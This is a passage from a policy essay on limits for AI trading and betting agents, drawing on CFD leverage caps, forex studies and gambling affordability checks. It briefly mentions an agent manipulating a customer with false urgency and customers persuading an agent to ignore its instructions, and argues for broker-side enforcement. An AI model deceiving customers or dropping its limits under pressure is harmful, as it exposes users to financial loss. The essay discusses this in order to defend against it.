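Suppose an agent falsely tells a customer who has just lost €2,000 that a rare opportunity closes in ten minutes, and the customer borrows money to take it. That looks like a strong case under the ban. An agent that cheerfully mentions popular options every morning, and costs users an average of €50 a year, probably isn't breaking the law, because ordinary persuasion is legal and the harm to each person is small. A regulator could argue that the harm to the whole group is significant, but would still have to show manipulation or deception. So although the ban applies to more companies than the Consumer Duty, it covers far less of what they do.

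### Europe's limits on CFDs

From August 2018, the European regulator ESMA capped the leverage that brokers could offer retail clients on CFDs. It didn't have to prove manipulation to do so. The caps, listed by Dillon Eustace (2018), are tighter for assets whose prices move more. Brokers must also start closing a client's positions when the money in the account falls to half the minimum deposit those positions require. The last column shows how far the price can move against a client who has €1,000 and uses all the leverage allowed before the broker must start closing positions.

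| Asset | Leverage cap | Largest position with €1,000 | Price move that triggers closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | €30,000 | 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | €20,000 | 2.5% |
| Other commodities, smaller share indices | 10:1 | €10,000 | 5% |
| Individual shares | 5:1 | €5,000 | 10% |
| Crypto | 2:1 | €2,000 | 25% |

Prices sometimes jump before a broker can close a position. If a currency suddenly moved 10% against a client with a €30,000 position and only €1,000 in the account, the loss would be €3,000. Another of the rules, negative balance protection, limits the client's loss to the €1,000, and the broker absorbs the rest. The measures also banned bonuses and other inducements to trade. For an AI agent, an equivalent inducement might be free use of a better model for customers who trade often.

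ESMA (2020) reports that the national rules that replaced its measures are meant to be permanent. Britain's rules also cover options that work like CFDs, so brokers can't avoid them by selling much the same product under another name.

### Australia's smaller losses

ASIC, Australia's financial regulator, introduced the same leverage caps on 29 March 2021, along with similar rules on closing positions, negative balances and inducements. ASIC (2022) found that retail clients' combined net losses fell by 91% in the first six months, from A$372 million to A$33 million per quarter. The number of losing accounts fell by 51%, and cases of clients owing more than they had deposited fell by 88%.

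These figures probably overstate the effect of the order. ASIC compared those six months with the previous 12, which included the market turmoil at the start of the pandemic, and it had no comparison group. If the loss figures subtract winners' gains, as the wording suggests, they can also change sharply. Suppose losers lose $100 million and winners gain $70 million in one quarter, then losers lose $80 million and winners gain $77 million in the next. The net loss falls by 90%, from $30 million to $3 million, although losers' losses fall by only 20%.

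Later figures in ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) suggest that most of the long-term fall in retail clients' losses came from having fewer clients. In the year to June 2024, retail clients lost about A$71 million a quarter after subtracting winners' gains, roughly a fifth of the level before the order. The number trading in a typical quarter had also fallen to about a fifth, from 512,000 to 110,000, so the average loss per client fell only from about A$730 a quarter to about A$650. This comparison is rough because the remaining clients may differ from those who left.

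ASIC attributes the decline partly to the order, and partly to brokers losing foreign clients and to the many people who try CFDs and soon stop. Clients who stopped trading probably saved money, but any who opened accounts with less regulated brokers may not have, so whether the decline is a success depends on how many did each.

ASIC also had to enforce the limits. It found that some brokers were letting clients with opposing positions put up less money than the rules required, so those clients could take on too much leverage. After ASIC intervened, 28 brokers refunded more than A$36 million. The order expires on 23 May 2027 unless ASIC renews it. Finance Magnates' *ASIC Sets Q4 Consultation on CFD Leverage Rules Ahead of 2027 Expiry* reports that ASIC planned to consult in late 2026 on amending and extending the order.

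### American currency traders and their European peers

An earlier American leverage cap, unlike Australia's, had a comparison group. In October 2010 the CFTC limited leverage for private currency traders to 50:1 on major currencies and 20:1 on others, while European traders could still use more. *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?* (Heimer and Simsek, 2017) compared the two groups before and after the cap took effect, using data from a social network that collected members' trades directly from nearly 50 brokers. The Americans and Europeans were similar in age, experience and trading style, and their trading had risen and fallen together before the cap.

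After the cap, the Americans' trading volume fell by about 23% relative to the Europeans'. Before the cap, the fifth of American traders who used the most leverage lost 44% of their money a month, 41 percentage points more than the fifth who used the least. After it, the gap was 18 points. High-leverage Europeans also did somewhat better in this period. Allowing for that, Heimer and Simsek estimate that the cap improved the results of the Americans who used the most leverage by 18 points a month, about 40% of their original losses. It had no significant effect on traders who used little leverage.

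Most of the improvement seems to have come from lower trading costs. At 200:1, a trader with $1,000 controls $200,000, so a spread of 0.02% costs $40, or 4% of their money, on every trade. At 50:1, it costs $10. Heimer and Simsek calculate that, with a spread of that size, trading costs explain about 60% of the losses among the heaviest users of leverage, so those losses don't necessarily mean the traders were bad at predicting currencies.

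After the leverage cap, brokers' spare capital fell by about 25% compared with similar firms that didn't serve private currency traders. Of the roughly 25 brokers that did, only four were left by the time of the study. But the spreads customers paid didn't rise relative to those in the wholesale market, so the cap didn't worsen prices for the traders who stayed.

The study also provides evidence on whether warnings work. In January 2010, nine months before the cap, the CFTC announced that it intended to restrict leverage to protect traders. Google searches for "forex leverage" reached a two-year high, but trading volume, the use of leverage and traders' returns didn't change significantly. Traders had evidently heard about the danger, yet they kept using high leverage until the cap took effect. The announcement wasn't designed as a warning, however, so a better one might have worked.

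The evidence is limited because everyone in the data had chosen to share their trades with a social network, and the fall in volume was much smaller from February 2011. The cap slowed people's losses, but the average American account was still losing 10% a month after it, compared with 17% before. For major currencies, the cap was also looser than the later European cap of 30:1.

### Limits on betting

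Gambling regulators limit how much people lose mainly by checking whether they can afford it. Britain already requires the light check described earlier, which looks for signs of financial distress. In 2023 the government proposed a fuller check for customers who lose more than £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days, with thresholds half as high for people under 25. The Gambling Commission began a pilot in August 2024 to test whether credit agencies could supply the data, so that most customers wouldn't have to send bank statements.

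The longer period matters for agents because one that lost £900 a day would never reach the daily threshold but would pass £2,000 on the third day. However, each company checks only its own customers, so an agent that spread its bets across five sportsbooks could lose almost £10,000 in 90 days without triggering the fuller check.

Britain also limits some products directly. Since 2025, online slot machines have had a maximum stake of £5 per spin, or £2 for people under 25, but sports bets have no such limit.

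In the United States, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko reintroduced the SAFE Bet Act in March 2025. It would require sportsbooks to check that a customer can afford to bet more than $1,000 in a day or $10,000 in a month. It would also ban them from using AI to track an individual's bets, create offers aimed at that person or design products such as microbets, which are bets on small events like the next pitch. A 2025 Illinois Senate bill proposed similar limits on AI. Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless legislators pass them first.

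These bills address AI that works behind the scenes, not assistants that customers talk to. A chatbot that turns "Lakers to win" into a betslip isn't obviously tracking anyone, making a personal offer or designing a product, but one that remembers a customer's earlier bets and suggests similar ones probably is tracking them. A blanket ban on tracking could prevent sportsbooks from using AI to spot customers in trouble, so any such law should exempt software used only for that purpose.

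### Settings for agents

The limits on CFDs and gambling suggest default settings for agents. The figures in the table are illustrative because nobody has tested them on agents.

| Setting | How it could work |
|---|---|
| Approval | The customer approves each trade unless they switch this off |
| Leverage | None at first, and never above the regulator's cap |
| Loss cap | The agent stops opening positions after losing 10% of the account in a month |
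| Turnover cap | The agent can replace the account's holdings at most four times a year |
| Cooling-off period | Looser limits take effect after 24 hours, stricter ones immediately |
| Prompts | The agent suggests no new trades for 24 hours after a large loss, unless the customer asks |
| Pay | Nobody who designs or sells the agent earns more because it trades more |

The broker should enforce the caps in its own systems, not just write them into the agent's instructions. A language model can misread an instruction, or a persistent customer may get it to ignore one. Caps in the broker's systems also apply to outside agents.

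A loss cap can do harm if it makes the agent sell everything after a fall. A cap that sold a customer's index fund during the crash of April 2025 would have locked in a loss just before prices recovered. The agent should therefore stop buying when losses reach the cap, but not sell ordinary shares. The European rule of closing positions at a set point makes more sense for leveraged positions, because the customer can lose the whole account on them.

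A turnover cap would limit trading costs directly. At the 0.2% spread used earlier, replacing all of an account's holdings four times a year costs about 0.8% of its value. The cap has to count the full value of leveraged positions. A trader with $1,000 who replaces a $5,000 position every week pays about $520 a year in spreads, or 52% of their own money. A cap of four times the account's value would let the agent buy at most $4,000 of shares a year, so it couldn't open even one such position. Regular purchases of an index fund with new savings shouldn't count towards the cap.

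Australian data give some support for limiting turnover. In ASIC's review, 59% of retail CFD clients with fewer than five positions a month lost money before fees, and 64% lost money after fees. For clients with more than 50 positions, the figures were 70% and 76%. Frequent traders may differ in other ways, but fees pushed more of them into a loss. Of the clients who used algorithmic trading, 62% lost money, compared with 68% of all retail clients. These clients chose to use algorithms, so the small difference doesn't show that automation helped.

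For betting, the cap could apply to expected losses instead of stakes. A $10 parlay on four coin tosses costs the bettor $1.70 on average, as much as about $37 of single bets. A customer with an expected-loss limit of $5 a week could place about $110 of single bets but only two such parlays. The sportsbook can calculate expected losses because it sets the odds.

Approval works only if people read what they approve. Someone who gets 40 requests a day will soon tap "yes" without looking, so an agent should make few requests and show the cost of each trade. The cooling-off period prevents a customer who has just lost $500 at two in the morning from immediately switching approvals off and telling the agent to win it back. British gambling sites already have to wait 24 hours before raising a customer's deposit limit.

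The setting on pay would be the hardest to adopt. Robinhood's annual transaction revenue equals about 0.9% of its customers' assets. It could earn the same from a flat 0.9% annual fee and have no reason to encourage trading, but people who buy and hold would pay far more than they do now, and frequent traders would pay less. A more modest rule would leave the broker's prices alone but forbid it from rewarding employees or model suppliers for trading volume, or training the agent to increase it.

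### Freedom, skill and offshore brokers

The Australian CFD and FX Association (2022), which represents brokers, argues that adults who understand the risks should decide for themselves. It says people who want risky products aren't necessarily inexperienced, and those who lose money haven't necessarily been harmed. This is true of some people, and a person who enjoys trading and can afford the losses may be worse off under a leverage cap.

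Many people who trade or bet misjudge their prospects, so their choices are a poor guide to what they would want if they judged them correctly. Heimer and Simsek offer a way to judge a limit without deciding whose beliefs are right. Suppose one trader is sure the euro will rise and another is sure it will fall. They bet $100 against each other, and each pays a broker $5. Both expect to gain, but together they end up $10 poorer whoever is right. If the $10 pays for staff and computers that could have done something more useful, society is poorer too. This argument leaves out the pleasure of trading, so it supports limiting large speculative bets more strongly than stopping small ones.

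Default settings also restrict freedom much less than bans do, because customers can change them. Limits that people have to switch on themselves would probably achieve little, since most bettors in the Stanford experiment didn't want them. It would be reasonable to make approval, turnover and loss caps defaults, and keep firm limits for leverage, where the evidence is strongest. Veyret's submission for the consumer group CHOICE asked ASIC to go further and ban CFDs for retail clients.

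A leverage cap can also hurt the few people who trade well, because a skilled trader with $1,000 makes less profit under a lower cap. The association says that leverage lets people with little money trade assets they couldn't otherwise afford. This argument is no longer strong for shares, because many brokers sell fractions of a share.

Regulators usually exempt experienced or wealthy clients from limits such as leverage caps, but the exemption doesn't pick out people who make money. In the year to June 2024, 70% of Australia's exempt "wholesale" CFD clients lost money, according to ASIC, a slightly higher share than among retail clients. Those wholesale clients lost about A$88,000 each, compared with A$3,400 for retail clients who lost money. Wholesale clients were only 6% of all clients but accounted for nearly two-thirds of combined losses after subtracting winners' gains. An exemption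 based on results would be fairer, but most traders would need years to prove their skill.

Some brokers also seem to use the exemption to get around the caps. The number of wholesale clients rose from about 2,600 to 7,900 in the quarter before the Australian order took effect. Five brokers accounted for most reclassifications of retail clients in 2023–24, and ASIC is now reviewing how brokers classify clients.

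The most serious practical objection is that strict rules drive people to unregulated companies. Euromoney's *Europe's retail FX CFD ban 'ineffective' before being scrapped* found little evidence that the European caps had done more than push business offshore. British bookmakers make a similar argument about affordability checks. The companies making this argument have a financial interest in it, but not every broker opposes caps. Edwards, as head of the broker Saxo Markets UK, supported the European rules in *Responsible leverage, Esma rules change the face of the industry*, saying they would make it harder for predatory firms to lead clients to trade beyond their means.

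A leverage cap can reduce total losses even if some traders move offshore to avoid it. Suppose each trader loses $1,000 a year without a cap. With a cap, those who stay lose $600 and those who leave lose $1,500. Total losses fall as long as fewer than about 44% of traders leave. In Heimer and Simsek's records, the heaviest users of leverage who stayed benefited greatly. The calculation also depends on how many traders leave under such caps and how they fare, which nobody seems to have measured.

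Regulators can make it harder for customers to move to offshore providers. After ASIC's review, some brokers blocked Australians from the websites of their offshore affiliates. Rules that most brokers accept also give customers less reason to leave. Ashurst's *ASIC extends CFD product intervention order for a further five years* reports that most respondents to ASIC's consultation opposed renewing the order, and the industry questioned the leverage caps in particular, but most respondents supported negative balance protection and the ban on inducements. AI agents could make moving easier, since a customer can connect the same chatbot to an offshore crypto exchange in a few minutes. That is a reason to choose limits that ordinary users will barely notice, such as a 24-hour wait before an agent can trade without approval.
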